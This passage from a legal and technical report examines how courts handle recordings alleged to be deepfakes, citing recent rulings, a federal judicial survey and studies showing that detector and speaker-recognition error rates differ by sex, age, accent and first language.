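Here D measures how far the two groups differ in everything a detector could observe. It is 1 if the groups never overlap and 0 if they are statistically identical. If D is 0.2, no detector can be right more than 60% of the time. Better generators and compression both reduce D.

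But D need not fall to 0. Longer recordings give a detector more data, and a generator that imitates video in general may still fail to reproduce the particular phone and room in a case. The formula also covers only the contents of the file, and other evidence may settle a dispute that no detector can. OpenAI may well be right that courts will never have a universal test, but a narrower test validated on files like the disputed one could still be useful.

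Vendors are more optimistic about their tools. Magnet Forensics, which sells software to police laboratories, has published a peer-reviewed study on AI-assisted media authentication. Peer review counts in favor of a method under *Daubert*, and many detectors lack it. But reviewers usually assess the paper without running the product, and the company has an interest in the result. The independent tests above also show that one product's success can't be assumed to hold for other products or for next year's fakes. The study would carry more weight in the landlord's case if an independent laboratory had repeated it with the same version of the software on compressed phone video.

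### Why accuracy figures go out of date

Accuracy figures can go out of date because new generators raise the false negative rate, as the DF26 results suggest. The false positive rate can also rise, even without new forgery methods, because ordinary phones and apps increasingly process genuine recordings with AI. Deshmukh and colleagues counted real photos as fakes if people had edited them with a phone's built-in AI. A court might disagree if the edit had only removed a stranger from the background and left the part relevant to the case unchanged.

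A vendor may also update its detector every month, in which case last year's test describes software it no longer sells. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, a plan for guidelines that the agency updated in August 2026, calls for testing on older and newer fakes, including low-quality surveillance footage and files compressed by social media. It also calls for periodic reassessment and a new test after every software update. Examiners would learn to run these tests themselves. The plan relies on AUC to summarize performance, but a court would also need the error rates at the threshold the expert used, or a calibrated likelihood ratio.

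For the landlord's analyst, the useful questions would be these:

- Which version of the detector produced the score, on what date, and at what threshold?
- Which generators made the fakes in the test, and had any of them come out shortly before the tenant's video appeared?
- Had the test files been through the same messaging app as the video, and did that include the genuine ones?
- How many genuine files did the test contain, and how many did the detector flag?
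- Who ran the test, and had the detector's developers already seen the files?

The answers should come with a copy of the detector used in the analysis. If the vendor replaces that version before the trial and keeps no copy, the tenant's expert can't repeat the analysis, and nobody can run the missing tests.

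## What have courts done when a recording is said to be fake?

Few judges have had to decide whether a recording is a deepfake. Those who have done so mostly heard witnesses, read sworn statements and watched or listened to the recording themselves. Rulings that depend on a detector's score are hard to find.

### How often it happens

The best count comes from a January 2026 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. The center asked federal trial and bankruptcy judges whether any litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording in their cases as a deepfake. The *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), the papers for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, reports that 15 of the 931 judges who replied had met such a challenge. Ten had seen one in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a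 total of about 24 to 28 challenges.

The researchers traced four of the cases, which show how loose the count is. In a federal trial in Illinois, the parties argued only about whether one of them could use a zoomed-in clip of a video the judge had already admitted. In a New York lawsuit between lawyers, the expert's report alleging manipulation came too late for the judge to consider it. A Texas case involved an informant whose false recording had led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government dropped that person's case without explanation, so the court file contains no ruling on the recording. The file in the fourth case showed no dispute about evidence, perhaps because the judge settled it orally.

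The survey probably undercounts fakes, because it counted only challenges, and a fake that nobody suspects goes unchallenged. More than half of the judges did not reply. The survey also left out state judges, who handle most American family disputes and protective orders. Erica Yew, a state judge in Santa Clara County, California, told NBC News that she thinks AI-made or altered evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, and that she knows of no central place where courts can record it. This is an informed impression, but nobody has the figures to confirm or refute it.

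*Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that no Canadian civil court had published a ruling on attempted deepfake evidence by late October 2026. The lawyer Emily Hazlett told Mach that most of the known Canadian cases were criminal ones in which somebody called credible evidence fake. Under the Canada Evidence Act, courts presume that an electronic record is genuine if the system that stored it was working properly. A phone that is working properly stores fake recordings as accurately as genuine ones, and the litigator Kelly Friedman argues that many deepfakes would easily meet this test.

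### Pointing to the technology

Of 905 federal judges who had never faced a deepfake claim, 745 said they would require the challenger to show something before they looked into it. When they described what would be enough, 42% mentioned some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35% mentioned an argument for suspecting the item. Only 3% would insist on an expert. Judges who had faced such a claim were less strict, and about half had required no initial showing.

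The clearest ruling comes from Iowa. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes the case of a woman who received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing and her own body, and she identified the man from a distinctive tattoo on his hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video. The defendant, Amyda, argued that prosecutors needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the video was made. He also objected that the video was a copy and that AI can now produce convincing fabrications.

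In *State v. Amyda* (October 9, 2026), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The prosecution had to produce only enough evidence for a jury to find that the video was what prosecutors said it was, and the court found the woman's testimony sufficient without relying on an expert or a detector. Iowa courts generally accept a copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. Amyda's lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court accepted that AI fabrication was a growing risk but held that speculation did not raise a genuine question.

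New York's highest court had come close to the opposite view eight months earlier. A family court had found that a mother abused her daughter by failing to protect her. The family court's findings rested entirely on videos that appeared to show the mother's former live-in boyfriend, Chief Judge Wilson (2026) wrote in *In the Matter of M.S.* The recordings came from a hacked security camera, according to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments to Challenge Admission*. A state police investigator testified that the living room in the house matched the one in the videos and that he had found objects shown in them, as amNewYork's *Child abuse ruling splits state high court* reports. The first appeal court thought any doubts affected only how much weight the videos deserved.

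The Court of Appeals reversed by four votes to three and held that the authentication evidence was legally insufficient. The majority reasoned that matching a video's details to a real place has become more suspect, because most forgers start with genuine footage and alter the part they care about. It also pointed to the technical skills of a man who had held the videos. It did not find that the videos were fake, and it said someone could have given adequate testimony about them.

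Judge Troutman objected in dissent that nobody had raised deepfakes in family court and that there was no evidence of fabrication, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence*. Judge Singas, also dissenting, thought the ruling would force parties to hire a video expert whenever an opponent claimed a recording was a deepfake.

The facts of the two cases differ more than this argument suggests. A matching room is good evidence only if a forger would have had trouble reproducing the room. In New York, whoever hacked the camera already had real footage of the room. In Iowa, a forger would have needed images of the woman's bedroom, clothes and body, and of the defendant's tattoo. A judge who considered who could have obtained the images needed for a forgery might have admitted the Iowa video and excluded the New York one under the same legal test.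 But the New York majority doubted the method in general terms, and lawyers there can now cite its opinion against videos from cameras that no one has hacked.

### A voice on the phone

Courts have traditionally let witnesses authenticate a recording by recognizing a voice, and voice cloning threatens this method in particular. A federal court in Virginia faced the problem in *Burnley v. Valentin*, decided on March 18, 2026. Burnley had settled a dispute with his neighbor Walburn. A man calling himself "Tyrone Jackson" then phoned Walburn's employer, LiveWire, with accusations about Walburn. Walburn said the caller was Burnley and asked the court to enforce the settlement. Burnley said the voice was either someone else's or an AI clone of his own.

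Walburn, as the party offering the recording, had to authenticate it, and he relied on two sworn declarations. *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (Berman, 2026) quotes both. In one, a LiveWire manager stated that the company had recorded the call in the ordinary course of business and that the court had an exact duplicate. In the other, Walburn swore that he recognized Burnley's voice. Burnley wanted a formal certificate and the names of everyone who had had access to the file. The judge held that the rules require neither, and that a gap in the record of custody does not matter if other proof shows that nobody has materially altered the item.

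The judge also held a hearing and played the recording. Walburn testified that he had had two or three conversations with Burnley four or five years earlier and had sometimes heard him outside. When Burnley asked how he could recognize the voice, Walburn answered, "I have ears." Burnley declined the chance to deny under oath that the voice was his.

The judge found that Burnley had made the call, relying on Burnley's refusal, Walburn's recognition of the voice, and an affidavit in which Burnley admitted making nearly identical accusations to Walburn's previous employer. Walburn had also argued that the caller knew where he parked his work truck, and that a former neighbor of Burnley's was named Tyrone Jackson, according to eDiscovery Today's *Audio Recording is Authentic, Rules Court, Rejecting Deepfake Claims* (2026).

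None of the judge's three reasons came from speaker recognition software or a deepfake detector. The voice evidence was the weakest of the three, because a few conversations years ago are a poor basis for recognizing anyone, and a good clone would have sounded right to Walburn too. The company's careful copying shows only that nobody edited the file afterward, so it can't rule out a cloned voice used during the call. The finding is persuasive because of the rest of the evidence, especially the earlier accusations. The judge could also draw an inference from Burnley's silence, which a court could not do against the defendant in a criminal trial.

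Daniel Capra, who drafts for the federal committee on evidence rules, criticizes the ruling in a memo in the committee's agenda book. He argues that recognition by someone who knows the voice is too low a standard for a suspected deepfake, since deepfakes fool such people. He thinks the judge would have benefited from a draft rule under which a challenger must first produce evidence of fabrication, and the other side must then prove that the item is probably genuine. But the rule probably would not have changed much here. Burnley offered no evidence of cloning, so his challenge would probably have failed at the first step, without the hearing the judge chose to hold.

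### Zooming in, and other objections

In the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, who had shot three men during unrest in Kenosha, Wisconsin, the prosecutor wanted to use an iPad's pinch-to-zoom to enlarge part of a video already in evidence. The defense objected to the zoom feature rather than the video, saying that Apple's zoom uses AI to manipulate the picture. Audrey Mitchell writes on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that the judge required the prosecution, as the party offering the evidence, to prove through an expert that zooming would not alter the footage. The prosecution had no expert ready and could not zoom in.

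The objection had some basis. Enlarging an image means filling in pixels that the camera did not record. Ordinary software calculates them from the neighboring pixels, which can blur or smooth an edge but does not add an object, while a generative tool may invent detail. Lars Daniel, a digital forensic examiner, makes this distinction in a *Forbes* article included in the committee's agenda book. A short statement from someone who knew which kind of processing the iPad used could have settled the matter. The prosecution had no such person on hand in the middle of the trial, so the judge's decision about who had to prove the point also settled it.

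Other American judges have responded in a variety of ways:

| Case | What a party claimed | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| *Huang v. Tesla* | Tesla would not confirm that a video of Elon Musk was genuine, because famous people are targets for deepfakes | Criticized the refusal, which would let any famous person disown a recorded statement |
| *United States v. Reffitt* | The defense asked an FBI agent whether AI might have altered a video of the January 6 riot | Allowed the questions, although the defense had nothing to support them |
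| *United States v. Khalilian* | The defense said a recording of threats could be a voice clone | Said that a witness who knew the defendant's voice was "probably enough" |
| *United States v. Martinez* (2026) | The defendant wanted to inspect wiretap equipment to show that recordings were fabricated | Refused, and left him free to argue the point to the jury |
| *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (2026) | A convicted man said that police camera footage of his arrest was a deepfake | Rejected the suit because some claims were too late and others needed a different procedure |

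In *Martinez*, the judge thought the government would be able to authenticate the recordings under Rule 901(b)(9), which covers systems that produce accurate results. Capra finds the outcome less than ideal because it sends an unsupported accusation to the jury. Another drawback is that a defendant who must offer evidence of fabrication may need the original equipment or file to get it, and the other side usually has both. A judge who demands evidence but refuses access makes the claim almost impossible to prove, even if it is true.

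### Why detectors are nearly absent

None of the seven recent rulings in Capra's memo admits or excludes a detector's score. *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a federal case in Nevada, comes closest. A man sued over a scuffle with casino security and said that someone had used deepfake technology to insert words he never spoke into police and casino footage. He pointed to a 2.44-second "jolt" in the casino's video. Because he was asking the judge to penalize the other side for tampering, he had to prove that tampering probably happened.

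The police department's systems administrator swore that the department cannot add material to its footage. The casino's owner filed a report from an audio and video forensic analyst, who called the files authentic "to a high degree of professional certainty". The plaintiff offered nothing in reply. The judge watched the footage privately, saw no sign of alteration and ruled against the plaintiff. The passage that Capra quotes from the ruling does not give the analyst's method or an error rate, but the judge had little reason to ask for them because nobody contested the report.

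Experts who supported a claim of fakery have done worse, though neither known case tested the science. In one, the New York report arrived too late. In the other, *Valenti v. Dfinity*, the defense wanted to disqualify the plaintiff's lawyers over remarks they had made on video, and the plaintiff offered an expert report that the videos were deepfakes. Mitchell reports that the judge sided with the defense and took the allegation as a sign that the law firm was protecting itself at its clients' expense.

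Several things probably keep detectors out of court. Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon (2026), a forensic specialist and two lawyers, doubt in *86% fake* that a proprietary detector can pass Rule 702 if it gives a confidence score without a record of how it reached that score. An expert who reports an 86% likelihood of fakery should be able to say whether compression or odd lighting could explain the result, and many tools don't help with that. An opposing lawyer could also question the expert at length about the error rates on real files described in the previous section. A small lawsuit may not justify an expert's fee, and someone who can win on a sworn statement has no reason to pay for an expert.

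Courts rely instead on evidence about where the file came from. Zotovic and colleagues prefer metadata and file structure, which another examiner can check by following the same steps. Daniel says that examining the source device is the only method that has consistently given a reliable answer in serious disputes. A genuine photo on a phone sits among thousands of others, with consistent times, names and system records. If a screenshot shows a threatening message that has no matching entry in the phone's message database, the screenshot is probably fabricated. Daniel concedes that if someone photographs a fake on a monitor, the phone will record it as a new photo. He sells this kind of examination and cites no error rate for it. Examining the device would not have helped the prosecutors in *Amyda*, because police never found it.

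A judge can also simply notice that something is wrong, but only if the forger was careless. In the California housing case *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), the judge spotted a deepfake by its monotone speech and mismatched lip movements, but said she lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to analyze the other suspicious exhibits.

### When fakery is the crime

The burden is reversed in a deepfake prosecution, where the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the material is fake. In September 2026 a jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in New Hampshire's first such prosecution. In *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, Sandle (2026) sees the case as a sign of a growing problem for lawmakers, which is how to prove that content is AI-generated when it is almost indistinguishable from real content.

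Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict does not show that these jurors doubted that the content was AI-made. But a detector's flag may be too weak to prove that a video is fake. A flag from the best open video detector in the previous section had a likelihood ratio of about 3.8 after retraining. If a jury began by thinking that a video was equally likely to be fake or genuine, that flag would raise the chance of fakery to about 79%. Even the landlord's imaginary detector, with its ratio of 18, would leave about a 1 in 20 chance that the video was genuine, which few people would call proof beyond reasonable doubt.

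Prosecutors therefore need evidence of how someone made the item. They might find the genuine footage that the forger altered, project files on the defendant's computer, or account records at the company whose software generated the video. This evidence also helps show who made the item, which no detector can do.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake when people know that fakes exist. Joshua Doolin, a defendant in the January 6 prosecutions, refused in 2022 to accept that publicly available videos of the Capitol were authentic, citing recent technological advances, according to Law360's *The Other Side Says Your Evidence Is a Deepfake. Now What?*. Tesla used the same reasoning when it refused to vouch for the Musk video.

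The bare claim that a recording is fake is almost worthless as evidence. A guilty man caught on a genuine video has at least as much reason to make it as an innocent man who has been framed, so it should hardly change a juror's mind. A denial under oath is slightly stronger evidence because lying under oath is punishable, which is partly why Burnley's refusal hurt him. But an innocent person may at first have little else to offer against a good fake. Judges who require some initial evidence should accept an alibi, or proof that the person had never been to the place in the video, and some of the judges in the survey said they would.

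A jury may still hear a claim that a recording is fake even if the claim has too little support for the judge to inquire into it. In *Amyda*, the Iowa Court of Appeals treated the deepfake theory as a question of the evidence's weight, which is for the jury to decide. The state supreme court later upheld that ruling. At trial, the defendant had argued without supporting evidence that the video was fake. The jury convicted him, though one doubtful juror could have prevented the conviction.

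*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes ways judges can already stop such arguments. Rule 403 lets a federal judge exclude evidence that would mainly mislead or confuse the jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. Judges can also control what lawyers say. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York threw out a judgment for the defense after its lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

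Mitchell adds that lawyers' professional rules already forbid frivolous claims, and that judges can issue standing orders requiring parties to raise deepfake objections before trial. These rules and orders help only if judges enforce them. In *Reffitt*, the judge let the defense's questions continue over the prosecution's objection, even after learning that the defense had no support for its theory.

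### Should the bar be higher?

Some scholars think the ordinary test for authentication is now too weak. Delfino (2025), a law professor's proposal to the federal committee, cites research finding that eyewitness testimony and metadata checks are unlikely to catch sophisticated fabrications. Grossman and Grimm have also urged the committee to adopt new rules. Capra himself sees a gap in the law. If the landlord produces solid evidence that the tenant's video is fake, the tenant's own testimony still meets the low test of Rule 901, so the landlord's evidence will have little effect on whether the jury sees the video.

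Seeing a fake may do lasting harm. Dalal, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfakes in Court*, draw on psychological research in which false information kept influencing people after it had been corrected. They suggest that judges hold a hearing well before trial and consider both whether the item is probably genuine and what would happen if it turned out to be fake. They think judges can do this under the present rules, by using Rule 403 to exclude a doubtful video whose potential for prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

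Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who wrote an early article on deepfakes in court, argues that courts' existing tools are enough to deal with them. Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026) summarizes her case. Courts dealt with faked double-exposure photographs in the 1860s, and later with Photoshop. The rules are flexible, and parties can challenge a file's origin, custody and integrity. Few deepfakes have appeared in federal courts. She knows of no case in which a lawyer knowingly offered one, and she thinks this is partly because lawyers have a duty not to present false evidence and risk losing the right to practice if they break it. Some people without lawyers have tried, and judges have caught them.

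Her account of the known cases is fair, but it can't include fakes that nobody noticed. A lawyer's duty also does little to stop a client who deceives the lawyer, and it doesn't apply to people who represent themselves. Judge Scott Schlegel of a Louisiana appeals court told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice with cheap software, make a threatening message, and get a restraining order from any judge in the country. That kind of hearing has no jury, and the judge who decides whether to admit a recording has usually already heard it. A stricter standard for admitting recordings would help less there than time to investigate.

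Pfefferkorn also suggests that judges could follow a minority view and let a witness authenticate a video only if the witness was at the scene. This would stop an honest person from vouching for a fake of something they never saw. It could also have kept out the Iowa video, because the woman in it was asleep. The New York decision shows that the standard for authentication may change even if the rules are not amended.

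The law professor Ed Cheng opposes a new rule for a different reason. If fakes become common, he expects jurors to stop trusting video for its own sake and to judge it by the honesty of whoever presents it, as they do with other testimony. He points out that no special rule keeps jurors from overrating eyewitnesses, although psychologists have shown that people overrate them. Capra replies that fakes would fool many jurors before they adjusted, and that a general distrust of video would count against genuine recordings as much as fake ones. Judging video by its presenter would also hurt truthful witnesses whom jurors are inclined to disbelieve, and for whom a video is the best hope of being believed.

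Capra thinks judges would be better than jurors at recognizing deepfakes, especially because they see so many cases, but 914 of the 929 judges in the survey had never faced a deepfake challenge. Among those 914, 55% of the judges who gave an opinion wanted the rules amended, compared with 5 of the 15 who had faced one. Fifteen judges are too few to show that experience changes minds, but their answers suggest that they did not generally feel helpless in these disputes.

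The best test of the argument would be a case in which a party brought timely, competent evidence that a recording was fake, and the jury saw the recording anyway because the standard was so low. There is no such reported case yet. In May 2026 the committee decided that an amendment was not warranted for now, citing the survey and the shortage of examples, but it kept working on a draft. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

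## Are the tools less accurate for some groups of people?

The tools are often much less accurate for some groups than for others. Researchers have found gaps by sex, nationality, age, ethnicity and first language. The worst-affected group varies with the product, its training data and the test material. A court needs the error rate for people like the one in the case, because the overall rate can be badly wrong for them.

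### One threshold, two error rates

Suppose the expert in the shopkeeper's case tests a speaker recognition system on 10,000 pairs of recordings, each pair from two different men (the figures are made up). In 9,500 pairs, both men have the majority accent. In the other 500, both have an accent that was rare in the training data, and the network treats their shared accent partly as a sign that the voices are the same.

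For speakers with the majority accent, scores average 0 when two recordings are of different men and 4 when they are of the same man. Both averages are 0.8 higher for speakers with the rarer accent. Scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1, and the expert reports a match when the score is above 2.33.

| | Majority accent | Rarer accent | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches | 94 of 9,500 | 32 of 500 | 126 of 10,000 |
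| False positive rate | 1.0% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| Equal error rate | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Worth of a match (likelihood ratio) | about 96 | about 16 | about 76 |

The overall false positive rate looks good because only 1 pair in 20 comes from the smaller group. The equal error rate doesn't show the problem even when the expert calculates it for each group, because that calculation uses a separate threshold for each group, while the software applies one threshold to everybody.

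Suppose the former employee has the rarer accent, and 20 other men with that accent were just as likely to have made the call. A match then makes it about 44% likely that he was the caller. A court that relied on the overall figure would put the chance at 79%.

In this example the smaller group's scores are only shifted, so a separate threshold for that group would fix the problem. If a group's same-speaker and different-speaker scores overlap more than other people's do, its equal error rate is also higher, and no threshold can separate the scores properly.

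### Speaker recognition

*Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (Toussaint Hutiri and Ding, 2022) describes a 2013 contest on mobile recordings in which all 12 systems did worse on women than on men, with an error rate about 49% higher on average. Researchers attributed the gap to a training set with two men for every woman and did not investigate other causes.

Toussaint Hutiri and Ding tested two neural networks that the organizers of a later contest had released as examples. The developers had trained the networks on nearly a million clips of 5,994 people, 61% of them men. The hardest test used about 551,000 pairs of clips from YouTube videos of celebrities, and both voices in each pair came from people of the same sex and nationality. About two thirds of the speakers were American.

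At the threshold that worked best overall, error rates were average for American men. For Indian women, the false positive rate was 13 times the average and the false negative rate was 1.3 times the average. On a measure that combines the two errors, accuracy was worse than average for every group of women except Americans. If a match multiplied the odds that two recordings came from the same person by 130 for the average speaker, it would multiply them by about 10 for an Indian woman.

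The figure of 13 is not suitable for use in court as it stands. The researchers tested public research models, not commercial products, and did not calibrate the scores to the conditions of a case. They took nationality from the benchmark's labels, which its creators based on citizenship as a stand-in for accent. India has seven languages with more than 50 million first-language speakers each, so "Indian" covers many accents. Some other groups, such as Italian and Irish women, were too small to give reliable results. Most speakers in the benchmark were between 20 and 50, so its averages are a poor guide to how accurate the software is for an elderly suspect.

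### Synthetic speech

The evidence on age is better for detectors of fake speech. Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025), in *SCDF*, took recordings of 50 members and guests of the European Parliament speaking five languages, made 236,000 fakes of their voices, and ran five detectors. The detectors had learned from either the 2019 or the latest edition of ASVspoof, a series of research contests on spotting fake speech. These were the equal error rates:

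| Detector and training data | Men | Women | Ages 20–39 | Ages 70 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, 2019 | 7.4% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| MHFA, 2019 | 15.4% | 11.7% | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| AASIST, latest | 15.9% | 13.7% | 16.3% | 16.2% |
| MHFA, latest | 11.4% | 11.8% | 9.2% | 16.7% |
| SLS, latest | 15.9% | 14.0% | 12.3% | 20.3% |

Four of the five detectors did worse on the oldest speakers than on the youngest, and the researchers concluded that fakes of older voices are more likely to go undetected. But there were only 50 speakers across five age bands, so each band had few people, and all of them were practiced public speakers. German was the hardest language for three detectors. For the first detector in the table, the equal error rate was 10.0% for German and 5.3% for Czech. The detectors' scores differed significantly between languages for the fakes but not for the 1,250 genuine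 clips.

Most of these detectors did slightly worse on men. *DeepFense* (2026) reports the opposite for five detectors also trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data, with higher equal error rates for women in every case. Detectors trained on the same data can therefore seem to disadvantage either sex, depending on their other components and the test recordings.

Published false positive rates by sex need checking before anyone relies on them. In *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) reported that the detector AASIST, using the same threshold for both sexes, wrongly flagged 35.8% of men's genuine recordings and 27.9% of women's. They reported the reverse pattern for a detector that used a different representation of sound, with 27.1% for men and 35.7% for women. However, the second pair of figures fits the paper's other results only if it measures the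 share of fakes that the detector passed as genuine.

The AASIST gap is doubtful too. The same team's *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026), published two months later, gives a gap of the same size in the opposite direction. Two other AASIST gaps match to three decimal places in both papers, so one paper probably has a sign wrong. A lawyer who quoted either figure could tell the court that the software is biased against the wrong group. The equal error rate avoids this problem because the two error rates are equal by definition. In the later paper, it was 24.9% for women and 21.4% for men.

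### Faces

Trinh and Liu (2021), in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, tested three popular deepfake detectors on faces balanced by race and sex, and found that error rates differed by up to 10.7% between racial groups. The faces in FaceForensics++, a widely used training collection, were overwhelmingly white. The makers of training fakes had also swapped faces between people of different races or sexes, which tends to produce irregular faces, so a detector could learn to associate certain kinds of face with fakery.

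In *A Comprehensive Analysis of AI Biases in Deepfake Detection*, first released in 2022, Xu, Terhörst and colleagues tested three detectors for bias beyond race and sex. They used a program to label five collections of deepfakes for 47 attributes, including hair, skin and accessories, so some labels are certainly wrong. For fakes with certain attributes, the error rate was several times higher than for fakes without them. Many attributes affected the error rates for genuine and fake images in a similar way. Staněk and colleagues cite another study in which accuracy differed by as much as 28.66% between men and women.

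These older detectors were trained on swapped faces. The newer AI-Face collection has 400,000 real faces and more than 1.2 million fakes from 37 generation methods, with labels for sex and skin tone, so developers can measure gaps in accuracy between groups on a wider range of fakes.

### Writing in a second language

AI-text detectors drew the most public attention. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum, and on 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

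The 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, which fits the explanation proposed by Liang and colleagues that people writing in a second language use a narrower range of words, so their writing resembles a machine's. When the researchers used ChatGPT to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose to 57%. However, ChatGPT had by then written part of the text, which weakens this support for the explanation.

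The writers of the two sets of essays also differed in age as well as first language, and one group was practicing for an exam. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) disputes the finding on other grounds. Turnitin, whose detector Liang and colleagues had not tested, reported no such bias on a larger collection of longer texts. The paper concludes that there was not yet enough evidence of bias, though bias would not be surprising in detectors that use perplexity. Turnitin was judging its own product, but longer texts do give a detector more evidence.

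Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech and also ran a current commercial detector, Plagramme, on Liang's essays. The table shows how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing:

| Test | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, English essays, 2023 | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Plagramme, same English essays | 23.1% | 0% |
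| Plagramme, Czech essays by learners and schoolchildren | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Plagramme, advanced Czech essays (29 in each group) | 0% | 3.5% |

The researchers found no systematic bias in Czech. The learners' essays were less predictable than the native pupils', probably because Czech has complicated word endings, and mistakes in spelling or grammar make text harder for a language model to predict.

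In English the gap is smaller than in 2023 but still serious. Plagramme flagged 21 of 91 human essays. Even if it caught every AI-written essay, a flag on such an essay would have a likelihood ratio of only about 4. Al Ali and colleagues found almost no relationship between Plagramme's scores and predictability, so the 2023 explanation doesn't account for these errors, and nobody has shown what causes them.

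*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), a much larger study, held the writer constant by comparing 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers before and after professional editing. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, 13 freely available detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 100%.

The detectors that flagged nearly everything are not evidence of bias against non-native writers, because the study included no native writers and the detectors might flag them just as often. A false positive rate of 0% isn't enough to recommend a detector either, since the study didn't measure how much AI-written text each one caught. Editing that made the texts sound more like a native speaker's lowered one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The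 author and content of each text stayed the same, so the detectors were reacting to the wording.

### Where the gaps come from

Unbalanced training data is one cause. In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) trained 384 fake-speech detectors on mixes ranging from all women to all men. For 31 of 32 kinds of fake, the error rate was higher for whichever sex was less common in the training data. *DeepFense* fits this pattern, since the gap reversed when the researchers trained on a collection in which about 81% of the recordings were of women.

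Balancing the training data doesn't always remove the accuracy gap between the sexes. It nearly did for detectors that analyzed a simple chart of the sound's energy. Detectors built on WavLM, a large speech model that others had already trained, kept most of the gap, probably because WavLM had picked up differences between the sexes from its own training data. Any pretrained model a developer builds on therefore needs balanced training data too, and a vendor may not know what data was used.

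Some of the difference in accuracy between men and women comes from the voices themselves. *Fair-Gate* (2026) separates the real effect of sex on pitch and resonance from patterns that exist only because of who was in the training data. Forcing a network to ignore everything related to sex may remove features that also help to tell one woman from another.

Tests drawn mostly from one population can hide these differences in accuracy. The smallest test set in the celebrity benchmark has 40 speakers, all with names beginning with E, and 62.5% of them are American. Names vary with language and culture, so choosing speakers by initial leaves some groups out.

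Recording quality can also create an accuracy gap that looks like a difference between groups of people. If the clips of Indian women came more often from noisy or heavily compressed videos, the recordings would explain part of their high error rate. Al Ali and colleagues found a similar problem in text. One of their detectors wrongly flagged 28% of the native pupils' essays and 48% of the learners', which looked like bias against learners. But the pupils' files contained an unusual invisible formatting character. After the researchers replaced it, the detector flagged 58% of the pupils' essays, more than the learners'.

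A researcher can separate the causes by recording both groups with the same equipment or by degrading clean recordings of both in the same way. The court may not need to know which cause is responsible, because if the employee has both the rare accent and the bad phone line, the relevant error rate is the one for that combination.

### What the court needs to know

For the threatening call, the relevant population should match the person on the recording in sex, language and accent. Otherwise, as in *Ahmed*, an accent that the defendant shares with many others will count against him.

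The same applies to writing. If the nurse learned English as an adult, as many of the ward's staff did, the linguist's reference texts must include texts by colleagues with the same first language.

A deepfake detector's accuracy may depend on the group to which the person in the recording belongs, but its errors may harm someone else. If a detector often flags genuine footage of men with a landlord's skin tone as fake, a tenant relying on a real video of him could lose her evidence.

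The defense should therefore ask for the false positive rate for the right group, at the threshold the expert used, and for the number of different people behind it. Recordings of 25 men produce 300 different-speaker pairs, but each man appears in 24 of them, so such a test is much weaker evidence than 300 independent comparisons. (A draft note to the proposed federal rule on AI output would have judges consider whether the training data represented the people concerned.)

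In the related English case *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a man challenged the force's use of facial recognition cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality because it had never checked, itself or through an independent test, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court accepted that a manufacturer might want to keep details of its software secret, but held that this did not excuse the force. It did not find that the software was biased. The ruling concerns the duties of public bodies and doesn't make a biased tool's output inadmissible, but a defense lawyer could use the same reasoning against a police laboratory that had never tested its speaker recognition software on people like the defendant.

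### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to calibrate the tools separately for each group. Toussaint Hutiri and Ding found that every group did better with its own threshold, and women gained most. In the May 2026 paper by Fursule and colleagues, separate thresholds for men and women narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 7.8 to 3.6 percentage points for one speech detector and from 5.4 to 1.4 for another, but hardly changed the gap in equal error rates.

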